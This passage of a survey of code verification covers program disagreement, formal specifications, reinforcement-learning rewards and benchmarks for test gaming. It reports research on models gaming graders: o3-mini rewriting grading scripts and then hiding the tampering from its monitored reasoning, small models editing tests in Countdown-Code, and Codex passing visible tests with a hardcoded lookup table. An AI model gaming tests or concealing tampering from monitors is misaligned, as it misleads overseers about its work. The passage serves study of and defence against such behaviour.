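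Suppose a model writes the faulty duplicate-removal candidate with probability q and a correct program otherwise. The inputs are the 27 three-item lists of the values 1, 2 and 3. Six of these lists expose the fault, so E = q × 6/27. Two programs disagree only when exactly one is faulty and the input exposes the fault, so I = 2q(1 − q) × 6/27.

| Faulty programs | Error E | Incoherence I | Lower bound I/2 |
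|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.067 | 0.093 | 0.047 |
| 90% | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100% | 0.222 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is close to the true error when few of the programs make the mistake. As more of them make it, the error rises but the programs start to agree again. If every program has the same fault, they always agree, and comparing them doesn't reveal it. Models can easily share a mistake when a description is misleading or an edge case is easy to forget.

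Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each task in HumanEval and MBPP, and compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 generated inputs per task. Among tasks where the programs made any errors, disagreement between programs revealed errors in 66% on HumanEval and 69% on MBPP. These are shares of tasks, although the paper's abstract describes them as shares of incorrect programs.

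On MBPP tasks where no disagreement appeared, 19% of outputs were wrong, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%. Some of these errors may come from unclear descriptions or faulty references in the benchmarks, but agreement did not guarantee that an output was correct.

Generating more programs per task improves detection but costs more. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of the affected tasks, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. Going from ten to fifty raised the cost from about $9 to $44. Making the model's output more random also improved detection, because the programs then had fewer mistakes in common. Tambon and Papadakis object that writing many versions becomes impractical for large programs, which is a good reason to use the method mainly on small functions.

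The researchers' claim that the method never raises a false alarm is true only if every input is permitted and has exactly one right output. Even when the alarm is real, a disagreement between programs doesn't show which one is faulty, so somebody still has to consult the specification. A majority vote would select a wrong program whenever most of the programs share a mistake.

### What a proof guarantees

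A formal specification states the precondition and postcondition in a language that a computer can process. The programming language Dafny has built-in support for such specifications. The programmer writes the precondition after *requires* and the postcondition after *ensures*, and a verifier uses an SMT solver to try to prove that the code meets this specification. The programmer often has to add loop invariants and other hints. In Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, and a small, fixed program called the kernel checks every step.

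If the proof succeeds, the program's output satisfies the postcondition for every permitted input, however large. Dafny also checks that the program stops, unless the user turns this check off.

A proof guarantees only what the postcondition states. If the postcondition for duplicate removal is "the output has no repeats", a program that always returns an empty list can be proved to satisfy it for input lists of every length.

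Less obvious gaps occur in practice. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, gave models 110 correct Dafny programs with comments and tests, and asked for the formal parts. One program searches an array for a value x and returns an index where x occurs, or −1 if it doesn't occur. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition with two conditions: if the result is −1, x is not in the array, and if the result is 0 or more, x is at that index. The correct program satisfied both, so its body passed the verifier. But this one would pass too:

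```dafny
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  ensures i == -1 ==> x !in a[..]
  ensures i >= 0 ==> i < a.Length && a[i] == x
{
  return -2;
}
```

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". If the result is −2, neither left side is true, so both conditions hold even if the program never reads the array. A third condition, that the result is at least −1 and less than the length of the array, rules this out.

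Faria and colleagues caught such gaps by testing the specification. When Dafny verifies a test, it uses only the postcondition of the function the test calls, not the function's code. One test searches for 2 in [3,2,1,3] and asserts that the result is 1. The two weak conditions also allow −2, so Dafny can't prove the assertion and the test fails, but it passes when the third condition is added.

Postconditions can also be too strong. Another attempt required the index of the first occurrence, which the comment hadn't asked for. The researchers caught this with a test asserting that searching for 3 in the same array returns index 0. The test should fail because index 3 would be equally correct.

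Two models working together produced annotations that passed both the verifier and the tests for 108 of the 110 programs. For all but four programs, the final preconditions and postconditions were logically equivalent to those experts had written. The researchers also reviewed 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. In seven of these, the program passed the verifier, and only the tests revealed a weak or missing postcondition. The results are encouraging, but the programs were small and already correct, and the tests were carefully written. A model that writes both the code and the postcondition has more opportunity to make the same mistake in both.

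### Matching the specification to the code

A weak postcondition allows outputs that the program never returns, and a verifier can look for them. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 2,389 Dafny problems. Its equivalence score requires proof that the code satisfies the postcondition and that any value satisfying the postcondition equals the code's output.

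For example, suppose a function returns the larger of a and b, but its postcondition says only that the result is at least a. The first proof succeeds. For the second, the verifier must prove that every value that is at least a equals the function's output. This fails because, when a = 1 and b = 2, the function returns 2, but the postcondition also allows 1, 3 and every larger number.

The score penalizes specifications that deliberately allow more than one answer. The corrected postcondition for the array search allows either position of 3 in [3,2,1,3], as intended in the comment. The second proof therefore fails, and the search would get no credit even though its code and specification are both correct.

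The two proofs also can't detect a misunderstanding that appears in both the code and the specification. If a model writes the faulty duplicate-removal candidate together with the specification "drop every item that equals the one before it", the two match. Zeng and colleagues therefore also have one model translate the formal specification back into ordinary language and a second model compare the translation with the request.

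In a test of 2025 models on new problems, with four attempts each, GPT-5 produced matching code and specifications for 2.65% of the problems, more than the other two commercial models. Many of these programs were simplified and didn't do what was requested. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 76% of an older, easier benchmark but none of the new problems. These rates are probably out of date, but the simplified programs still show that a model can meet the scoring criteria by making the task easier.

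### Should graders require proofs?

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that coding benchmarks should require proofs as well as tests. When most models pass every test in a benchmark, the tests no longer distinguish careful code from code that happens to pass, and more tests would catch only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of. A proof covers all permitted inputs. They add that developers have little reason to train models to write proofs if benchmarks reward only passing tests.

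The main evidence comes from Verina, a set of 189 short programming tasks in Lean. Each task has a formal specification, tests and a hidden reference solution. Two models wrote a program for each task. If the program passed the tests, the same model had 50 attempts to prove it correct, and then 50 attempts to prove that it violates the specification on some permitted input.

| Result on Verina | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
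|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 | 35 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 | 101 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 8 |
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 |

Of the programs that passed the tests, only 20% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% of those by GPT-5.1 were proved correct. On VeriBench, another set of 153 Lean tasks, each model proved one program correct.

This measures how well the models write proofs. It doesn't show that the tests let wrong code through, since the researchers found no program that passed its tests and was provably wrong. They concede that most of the unproved programs are probably correct, but argue that a user still has no verified reason to trust them. That is fair, but a grader that required a proof would have rejected at least 70% of the programs that passed the tests, most of them probably correct. Newer models may do much better.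 Kim and colleagues' more recent agent proved most of its C-to-Rust translations correct, although comparing two programs is a different task.

Amrollahi and colleagues also wrote formal specifications for six real bugs from SWE-bench projects that the projects' tests had missed. One was in sympy's function for generating derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The old code compared each rearrangement with the sorted list instead of the original list, so for [1,0] it accepted [1,0] itself, where nothing has moved. This violates the formal specification, which requires every accepted rearrangement to differ from the original at every position. The fixed code satisfies the specification.

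A function that rejects every rearrangement would satisfy it as well, just as the empty list has no repeats. The researchers say this is deliberate, because each specification targets one bug. But they wrote the specifications after the bugs were known, and selected the six from about twenty attempts. The formulas have a median length of 28 lines, so the cases show that a short formula can express such a bug, but not that someone writing the specification in advance would have thought of it.

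The main objection to proof-based grading is that somebody must still check the specification. Amrollahi and colleagues accept this and want human experts to review each specification when a benchmark is built. They expect this to be easier than reviewing tests, because a formal specification is a single statement with an exact meaning, whereas reviewers have to guess the intention behind a test suite from its examples. They also note that one specification works for every model tested on the benchmark, so the reviewing effort per model soon becomes small.

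Experts make mistakes too. BIRD's human-written reference queries were often faulty, and an earlier review that Zeng and colleagues cite found that 10% of the expert-written specifications in one Dafny collection did not fully express the task. The argument about cost also applies only to benchmarks, because new code normally needs a new specification, which one team uses for one program. The person who requested the program may also be unable to read Dafny or Lean.

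Translating the specification back into ordinary language helps, but about one in six translations failed in Zeng and colleagues' test, as judged by a model. Concrete examples are easier to check, because someone who can't read the array search's postcondition can still decide whether −2 is an acceptable answer.

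## How reinforcement learning games test suites

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores a model's outputs with an automatic check, usually a test suite in the case of code, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A wrong program that passes the tests therefore trains the model to write more programs like it, whereas in a benchmark it would only make the reported score slightly too high. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on rewards for programming tasks and recommends running the code as the main source of reward whenever tests are available.

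### The training loop

One widely used training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each task, it goes through five steps:

1. The model writes several programs.
2. A sandbox runs the tests on each program.
3. Each program gets a reward R, usually 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
4. The trainer calculates each program's advantage, which compares its reward with those of the other programs in the group:

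   A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

5. The trainer adjusts the model so that programs with a positive advantage become more likely and programs with a negative advantage become less likely.

If every program in the group passes, or every program fails, there is nothing to compare, so the group has no effect on the model.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the duplicate-removal task, and the trainer uses the four tests that the faulty candidate passes. The mean reward is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation:

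| Program | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1 |
| Compares each item only with the last one kept | 1 | +1 |
| Crashes | 0 | −1 |
| Returns every list unchanged | 0 | −1 |

The update reinforces the error as strongly as the solution, because the rewards contain no information that separates them.

In a simplified example, suppose a model starts by writing a correct program 20% of the time, a faulty program that passes the tests 10% of the time, and a program that fails them 70% of the time. If each update multiplies the probabilities of both passing programs by the same factor, their ratio stays 2 to 1 as the failing programs disappear. The model ends up writing the correct program 67% of the time and the faulty one 33%. Its pass rate has risen from 30% to 100%, but its rate of false accepts has more than tripled. In real training, the ratio can drift in either direction.

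False accepts have the strongest effect on hard tasks, because the group may contain no correct program. If the faulty program is the only one of the four that passes, its advantage is +1.73.

### Accidents, special-casing and tampering

An incorrect program can earn a reward by accident, by special-casing or by tampering. An accidental false accept happens when the tests miss an ordinary mistake, like the one in the duplicate-removal candidate. The model can make such a mistake without any information about the tests, but training still reinforces it.

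Special-casing means writing code that fits specific tests, for instance by storing their answers. The model has to know or guess the tests, and programming problems often include sample tests in the question. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), which presents a method for generating training tests, therefore excludes problems whose only test appears in the question.

Tampering means changing the grader or the problem so that a pass no longer depends on a correct answer. It is possible only if the program, or the agent that writes it, can access something the grader relies on. Adding tests can expose accidental errors and special-casing, but it does not help if the program has disabled the tests.

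When reward depends only on test results, all programs that pass the tests earn the same reward, whether or not they follow the specification, so training can reinforce any of them. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because the training update depends only on the reward.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known case of tampering at OpenAI, which *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The model, o3-mini, could edit both the code and the test files, and it first learned to tamper openly, for example by rewriting grading scripts. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed the tampering, the model kept tampering but learned to leave it out of its written reasoning. Because the training took place on OpenAI's private systems,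 outsiders could not easily determine which part of it had caused the behaviour.

### A small environment for measuring tampering

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code to study that question with small open models. In this number game, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Given 2, 3 and 7 and the target 13, for example, it could submit 2 × 3 + 7. The model receives the problem and the test in separate files and can edit both, so it could instead change the target to 12 and submit 2 + 3 + 7, or change the test to accept any answer.

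The training reward depends on whether the test file reports a pass. A second check compares each answer with the original problem, but its result does not affect training. An output counts as gaming if it passes the test file but fails the second check. This measurement is exact because arithmetic is easy to check.

Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to game the test. The other six improved at the actual task, although they could also have tampered with the test.

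The researchers then prepared all six models the same way, by fine-tuning them on worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed the test file. In about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, o4-mini had tampered when it could not find an answer.

After this fine-tuning, the models still rarely gamed the test. Within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the most susceptible models were gaming it much more often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually gamed the test in 96.3% of its answers, and Qwen3-8B also reached a very high rate. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

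A control experiment suggests that the few bad examples caused the gaming. When the researchers removed them and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gaming stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems legitimately. In another experiment, they fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples and varied only the share that showed tampering. Gaming began later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. Two of the models also ended with lower gaming rates at 5%, but Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at all three shares.

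The fine-tuning examples also affected how the models gamed the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on examples of tampering, almost always changed the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to game the test through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number.

Some of this behaviour carried over to HumanEval. The researchers showed each model up to three of the tests for a task and hid the rest. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share judged to be gaming the tests rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. The models now stored expected answers in their code instead of changing the tests. These rates are less certain than those for the number game because a language model judged the programs, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

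Khalifa and colleagues also tried to stop the gaming during training. Telling the model not to change the tests reduced gaming but hurt its honest performance, and with the stricter of two wordings the model stopped solving problems altogether. Reducing the reward for tampering from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 was more effective. All three values brought gaming below 20% while honest performance continued to improve, and larger reductions worked better.

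*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports another approach in the same environment, with tampering in 10% of the worked solutions. A second model learns to distinguish the trained model's outputs from the worked solutions, and outputs that resemble the solutions receive a higher reward. The trained model solved almost as many problems as one trained on the true reward, with very little gaming. This is probably because the second model can use tampering to identify the trained model's outputs once it is more common in them than in the worked solutions. The method therefore depends on mostly honest worked solutions, and the researchers do not claim that it always prevents gaming.

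### Exploit rates in larger tasks

The number game takes one step and offers an obvious way to tamper. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on longer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. Each task has an honest solution, but the working folder also contains shortcuts. An agent might find precomputed answers in a neighbouring file, or notice that the visible checker requires a results file but never confirms that the results are real.

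The benchmark records every command and file access, then applies fixed rules to identify exploits. It grades the answers separately, outside the agent's sandbox. An agent that copied a precomputed answer can therefore be correct and still count as having used an exploit, so the exploit rate does not measure how often programs are wrong.

The closest comparison of training methods is between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, used them in 13.9% (10.0 to 18.5%). The comparison does not follow one model before and after reinforcement learning, and the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the result is an association,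 as Thaman describes it.

Models from other companies followed the same pattern. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, while the reasoning models ranged from 6.8% for o1 to 11.8% for o3. These comparisons are weaker because the models differ in many undisclosed ways.

The very low rates are imprecise. Thaman describes ten instances of each type of task per model, with six steps in each, plus 35 chains of linked tasks. That gives about 70 observations for each type, so a single exploit would produce a rate of about 1.4%. Yet the rates for DeepSeek-V3 range from 0.4 to 0.8%, which this design cannot produce. One or two exploits could not explain the gap between 0.6% and 13.9%, but small differences between the best models mean little.

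Task difficulty affected every model's exploit rate. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts, which raised the median honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploit rate rose to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%, although Claude's increase is not statistically significant on its own. This fits the advantage calculation, in which a false accept gets the largest boost when honest attempts fail. However, Thaman tested finished models and did not observe their training.

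Thaman removed shortcuts by restricting access to files, protecting the grader and checking intermediate steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find shortcuts that these measures do not cover.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports a training experiment in which four open models were given descriptions of known exploits. During reinforcement learning, the models' pass rates then rose on the vulnerable grader but stayed near zero on a stricter one.

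### Stricter tests in the reward

Better tests can reduce accidental false accepts. In a controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model wrote better programs when trained with the improved tests in CodeContests+. *Klear-CodeTest* reports a similar benefit from its generated tests.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a study of training for mathematics and code, examined two kinds of grading error by adding problems with flawed tests to separate training runs. One run included problems with weak tests, which can pass incorrect code, and accuracy dropped suddenly partway through. Another included problems whose tests might reject correct code. The model in that run stopped improving early, possibly because it had learned to avoid correct algorithms that had earned no reward.

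For their main training run, the researchers wrote tests for difficult edge cases and removed problems that accept more than one answer. Removing these problems avoids many false rejects, but the model gets no practice with specifications that allow several answers.

Generating more tests can introduce false rejects, because some of the expected answers will be wrong. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) deals with this by basing the reward on the share of tests passed. If one of ten tests has a wrong expected answer, a correct program passes the other nine and gets most of the reward instead of none. But a faulty program that fails one valid test gets the same reward.

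*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng et al., 2026) used human solutions to filter generated tests, keeping a test only if those solutions agreed on its output. Even then, when a solution labelled correct failed a new test, the test, the label or the whole problem could be at fault. The paper kept only 2,723 of 12,275 problems to make the labels more reliable.

Adding a second goal to the reward can favor wrong code. When Chambon and colleagues simply added a reward for speed, scores that combined speed and correctness rose by 15%, but scores for correctness alone fell by 2 to 4%. A program can run faster by skipping work that the specification requires, so their better reward schemes kept a separate test of correctness.

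### Equivalence checking in the reward

A bounded equivalence checker can look for incorrect code that a fixed test accepts. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues at the University of Illinois, describes ReViSQL-BIRD, a training method that uses such a checker. Text-to-SQL training usually gives a reward of 1 if the generated query returns the same result as the reference query on one stored database, and 0 otherwise.

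The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model, with this reward for 300 steps. They used VeriEQL to look for small databases on which a rewarded query and its reference would return different results. It found such a database for between 28.8% and 38.4% of the positive rewards over the course of training, averaging 32.8%. The share did not fall as the model improved, which is what the simplified calculation predicts when wrong and correct programs earn the same reward, although persistent false alarms could also keep the share steady.

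In one case, the question required the average total of a customer's orders, but the generated query averaged the prices of the individual items. Both calculations gave the same number on the stored database because each of the customer's orders contained one item. For a single order with two items priced at 10 and 20, the reference query would return 30 and the generated query 15. The smallest bound that reveals this difference is two rows per table.

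The researchers then included VeriEQL's verdict in the reward:

- 0 if the result on the stored database is wrong;
- 0.8 if that result is right but VeriEQL refutes equivalence;
- 1 if that result is right and VeriEQL does not refute equivalence.

VeriEQL runs only after the results on the stored database match. It searches databases with at most two rows per table, for up to 30 seconds per check.

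The same group of four shows how little this can change. Suppose VeriEQL refutes the wrong query that passes:

| Query | Original reward | Advantage | New reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.21 |
| Wrong but passes | 1 | +1 | 0.8 | +0.77 |
| Fails | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Fails | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.99 |

Training now reinforces the correct query more than the wrong one, but it still raises the wrong one's probability. If the wrong query is the only one that passes, its advantage is +1.73 under both the old reward and the new one, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction.

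When all four queries pass but VeriEQL refutes one, every advantage is zero under the original reward. Under the new reward, the mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the refuted query gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. A reward of 0.99 for the refuted query would give the same advantages, again because they are divided by the standard deviation.

A refuted query gets a negative advantage only if the group's mean reward is above 0.8. ReViSQL-BIRD uses groups of 16, so if VeriEQL refutes one query, at least 13 of the other 15 must earn the full reward for that query's advantage to be negative. The penalty therefore discourages refuted queries mainly on questions that the model already answers well. These figures leave out the other deductions in ReViSQL-BIRD's reward, and its training method limits updates slightly differently from GRPO.

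Countdown-Code gives some reason to expect that a small penalty can still help. Setting the reward for tampering at 0.75 brought gaming below 20%, even though a tampering program with that reward can have a positive advantage when most attempts fail. As honest solutions become more common, the mean reward rises and the penalty starts to work, but this depends on the model finding some honest solutions first.

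### What the ablation can and cannot separate

The trained model answered 91.4% and 93.8% of the questions correctly on two expert-corrected versions of a BIRD test set, each with 498 questions. The researchers compared this model with versions that lacked some parts of the method. The table gives the change from the original Kimi-K2.6, in percentage points:

| Training | Only reference queries corrected | Questions and hints corrected too |
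|---|---|---|
| Original BIRD data, full ReViSQL-BIRD reward | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| Corrected data, result-only reward | +7.2 | +5.0 |
| Corrected data, full ReViSQL-BIRD reward | +10.0 | +8.8 |

Correcting the training data mattered much more than changing the reward. Experts reviewed a sample of about 2,500 training questions and changed the reference query in 52% of them. Many of the original references omitted DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates. A model trained on the uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it. It had learned the mistake from the references, so no equivalence checker that uses the same references could have corrected it.

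The full reward improved results by 2.8 and 3.8 points over the result-only reward, or about 14 and 19 questions. Besides the VeriEQL equivalence check, the full version instructs the model to apply each hint that comes with a question, and deducts 0.1 if the model leaves out a required step. In a pilot test, this supervision reduced the failures caused by ignored hints from 8 of 33 to 1 of 23. The researchers did not test the equivalence check separately, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement, if any, came from it.

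### Spurious refutations

The researchers call every refuted reward a false positive, their term for a false accept. But a refutation only means that VeriEQL's model of the two queries produced different results, so the generated query may still be correct.

Translation into VeriEQL's logic can cause false alarms. ReViSQL reduces every column to either an integer or text, although SQL also has dates and often converts one type into another automatically. Klopfenstein and colleagues had to improve VeriEQL's support for dates, text and type conversions before using it in SpotIt. They also reran the queries on each database where VeriEQL had found a difference, and 4 to 7% of the differences disappeared. ReViSQL's description does not include this step.

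Some questions allow several correct answers. For a request such as "list any two papers", the researchers changed the reference query to return all the papers, and the stored-database test accepts any two of them. An equivalence checker that compares the queries directly can refute a correct answer, because returning two papers is not equivalent to returning all of them. The paper does not state whether such questions were exempt from the equivalence check.

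An ambiguous question can have the same effect. When the researchers examined 64 failures of the final model, they attributed 44 to ambiguity and 20 to the model. In the SpotIt audit, the generated query was clearly wrong in 26% of the differences inspected. If that rate applied here, about 9% of the positive rewards would be false accepts, rather than 33%. Nobody has measured the true figure, but it is probably higher than 9% because experts had corrected the reference queries in the training data.

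The best argument for giving a refuted query a reward of 0.8 instead of 0 is that some refutations are spurious. With a reward of 0, the refuted query in the group of four would have an advantage of −0.58, so if it were correct, training would make a correct answer less likely. With a reward of 0.8, its advantage is +0.77. The researchers justify the smaller penalty by citing timeouts and unsupported SQL features, but those cases produce an inconclusive verdict and already receive the full reward.

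### Full reward for inconclusive verdicts

A query that VeriEQL cannot translate, or cannot decide within 30 seconds, earns a reward of 1 if its result on the stored database is right. A wrong query can also earn 1 if it differs from the reference only on databases larger than those VeriEQL checks. Suppose the question asks for customers with more than five orders, and the generated query returns those with at least five. If no customer in the stored database has exactly five orders, both queries return the same result. VeriEQL also finds no difference, because it checks only databases with at most two rows in the orders table, where no customer can have five orders.

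Giving full reward to inconclusive cases protects correct queries that use features VeriEQL doesn't support, such as window functions. A penalty would discourage the model from using these features even where they are the natural solution. But giving full reward also creates a new way to game the reward. If the model can write the same wrong query in two forms, and VeriEQL can translate only one of them, the other form receives 1 instead of 0.8, so training may favour code that the checker cannot analyse.

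There is no evidence that this happened with ReViSQL-BIRD. The researchers report how often VeriEQL refuted a rewarded query, but not how often its verdict was inconclusive or whether that share changed during training. A rising share would be a warning sign, but it could also mean the model was using more advanced SQL for good reasons. Telling these apart would require inspecting a sample of the undecided queries.

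## Detecting test gaming with held-out tests and code review

A rising pass rate can mean that a model writes better programs, or only that its programs fit the tests more closely. To find out which, a tester can run held-out tests, which the model never sees. A reviewer, now often another language model, can also read the code or the log of the model's messages, commands and command output.

### The held-out gap

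The held-out gap compares two test suites for the same program:

gap = pass rate on the visible tests − pass rate on the hidden tests

The comparison is fair only if the hidden tests add no new requirement, so that a program that meets the specification passes both suites. Suppose the visible tests for duplicate removal are the four sorted lists that the faulty candidate handles correctly, and the hidden tests are [8,9], [5,5,6], [1,2,1] and [2,3,3,2]:

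| Program | Visible | Hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Compares each item only with the last one kept | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Keeps last occurrences | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Stores the visible answers, returns other lists unchanged | 100% | 25% | 75 |

If the specification requires keeping first occurrences, all three gaps reveal wrong programs. If the specification is only "remove duplicates", the hidden tests add a requirement about order, and the program that keeps last occurrences is not wrong.

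Like any pass rate, the gap depends on the chosen inputs, so adding more sorted lists to the hidden tests would shrink it for the honest mistake. A gap of zero can also be misleading, because even a program that fails every test has no gap.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 systems programs that agents had to build from a specification and a bare outline of the code. The reference programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task has an average of 59 visible and 93 hidden tests, and its reference program passes all of them, so the two suites are at least compatible.

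Each visible test covers one feature, while the hidden tests combine features. For an SQL database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. A hidden test can require all three in one query. The specification given to the agent states that users will combine features this way.

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. A search program repeatedly asked the agent for revisions. Two of the three search methods, AIDE and Autoresearch, used the pass rate on the visible tests to decide which version to build on.

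In roughly 2,000 runs, nearly all agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden score was 43 to 48 points below its visible score with every search method. Weaker models generally had larger gaps between the two scores, and longer searches did not reliably close them.

The gap also grew with the size of the reference program. At the 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, it rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or 28 according to the abstract. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But the fit has an R² of only 0.21, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Only eight of the tasks are long, and some of those have few hidden tests. The SQL database has 11, so one test changes its score by nine points.

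### Three programs that passed the visible tests

One task was to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler calculated a fingerprint of the source file, looked up that fingerprint in the table and produced instructions that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

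Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE discarded it and kept the lookup table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Reinforcement learning with the same tests as its reward would favour the table for the same reason.

An agent's SQL database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns were available. In one hidden test, a query joins employees with their departments and groups them by a department column. The grouping code cannot find that column because only the joining code has a record of it. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, and the program contains no stored answers. The failure is closer to the honest mistake in duplicate removal, but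 on a much larger scale.

The last case is Claude's C Compiler, which consists of 186,000 lines of Rust. According to Zhao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under continuous human supervision. Its developers had tested it on GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 C programs, and it handled all of them. On SpecBench's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones.

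Almost all of the compiler's hidden-test failures involve invalid programs, which it should reject. For instance, it accepts a *break* statement outside any loop and a call that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The hidden suite has 61 tests of invalid programs, and the published pass rates imply that the compiler failed roughly 48 of them. It passed more than 97% of the hidden tests that combine features in valid programs.

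This 14.5-point gap cannot result from gaming SpecBench's visible tests, because nobody developed the compiler against them. It shows that the torture suite, which contains only valid programs, doesn't test how a compiler handles invalid ones. The visible tests don't either, so these hidden tests do more than combine features that the visible ones cover. They are still legitimate if the specification covers invalid programs, and the C standard requires compilers to report errors like these.

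### Does showing the agent more tests help?

Zhao and colleagues expanded the visible suite with tests that combine features and left the hidden suite unchanged. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the SQL database, a drop equal to about three of the 11 hidden tests, but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. It hardly changed on several other tasks.

They suggest that extra tests help an agent that could have built the combination but had no reason to try. If the combination is too hard for the agent, more tests only add requirements that it cannot meet together. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the experiment covers few tasks.

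### Gaming or inability?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", reasoning that a genuine solution would pass both suites. But an agent can also fail the hidden tests because the task is too hard for it. That explanation fits the findings that the gap is larger for weaker models and grows with code size. When the researchers sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, while isolated features and missed edge cases were much more common.

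The gap is therefore a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but a poor measure of gaming. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the database works, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to change how a model behaves, because a model that stores test answers needs a different remedy from one that cannot design a database.

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, shows how code can be wrongly labeled as gaming. Agents tried to speed up GPU kernels. The visible score measured the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score measured the training speed of a whole model that used it. In 73.8% of cases the visible score improved and the hidden one did not, and the researchers counted all of these as gaming. But the hidden score measured a different goal, and a correct, faster kernel can leave it unchanged if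 the kernel accounts for little of the model's running time.

Three of the four researchers behind SpecBench, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang, also helped create AIDE, one of the search methods compared. The results don't favor AIDE, which selected the lookup table and produced OpenCode's largest gap. Still, the overlap is a reason for an independent team to repeat the comparison of search methods.

### Tests that contradict the specification

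Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated gaming from inability in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests wrong. In the duplicate-removal task, they might change the expected result for [1,1,2] from [1,2] to [1,1,2]. A program could then pass only by violating the specification. A second version of each task keeps the original check and adds one that contradicts it, so no function that always gives the same output for the same input can pass.

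Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for 103 LiveCodeBench problems and for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers ran the altered SWE-bench tests on the developers' patch and on an empty patch, and removed any task where either patch passed, which left 349 tasks. Agents could read and edit the tests and had several attempts. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that contradicted the description.

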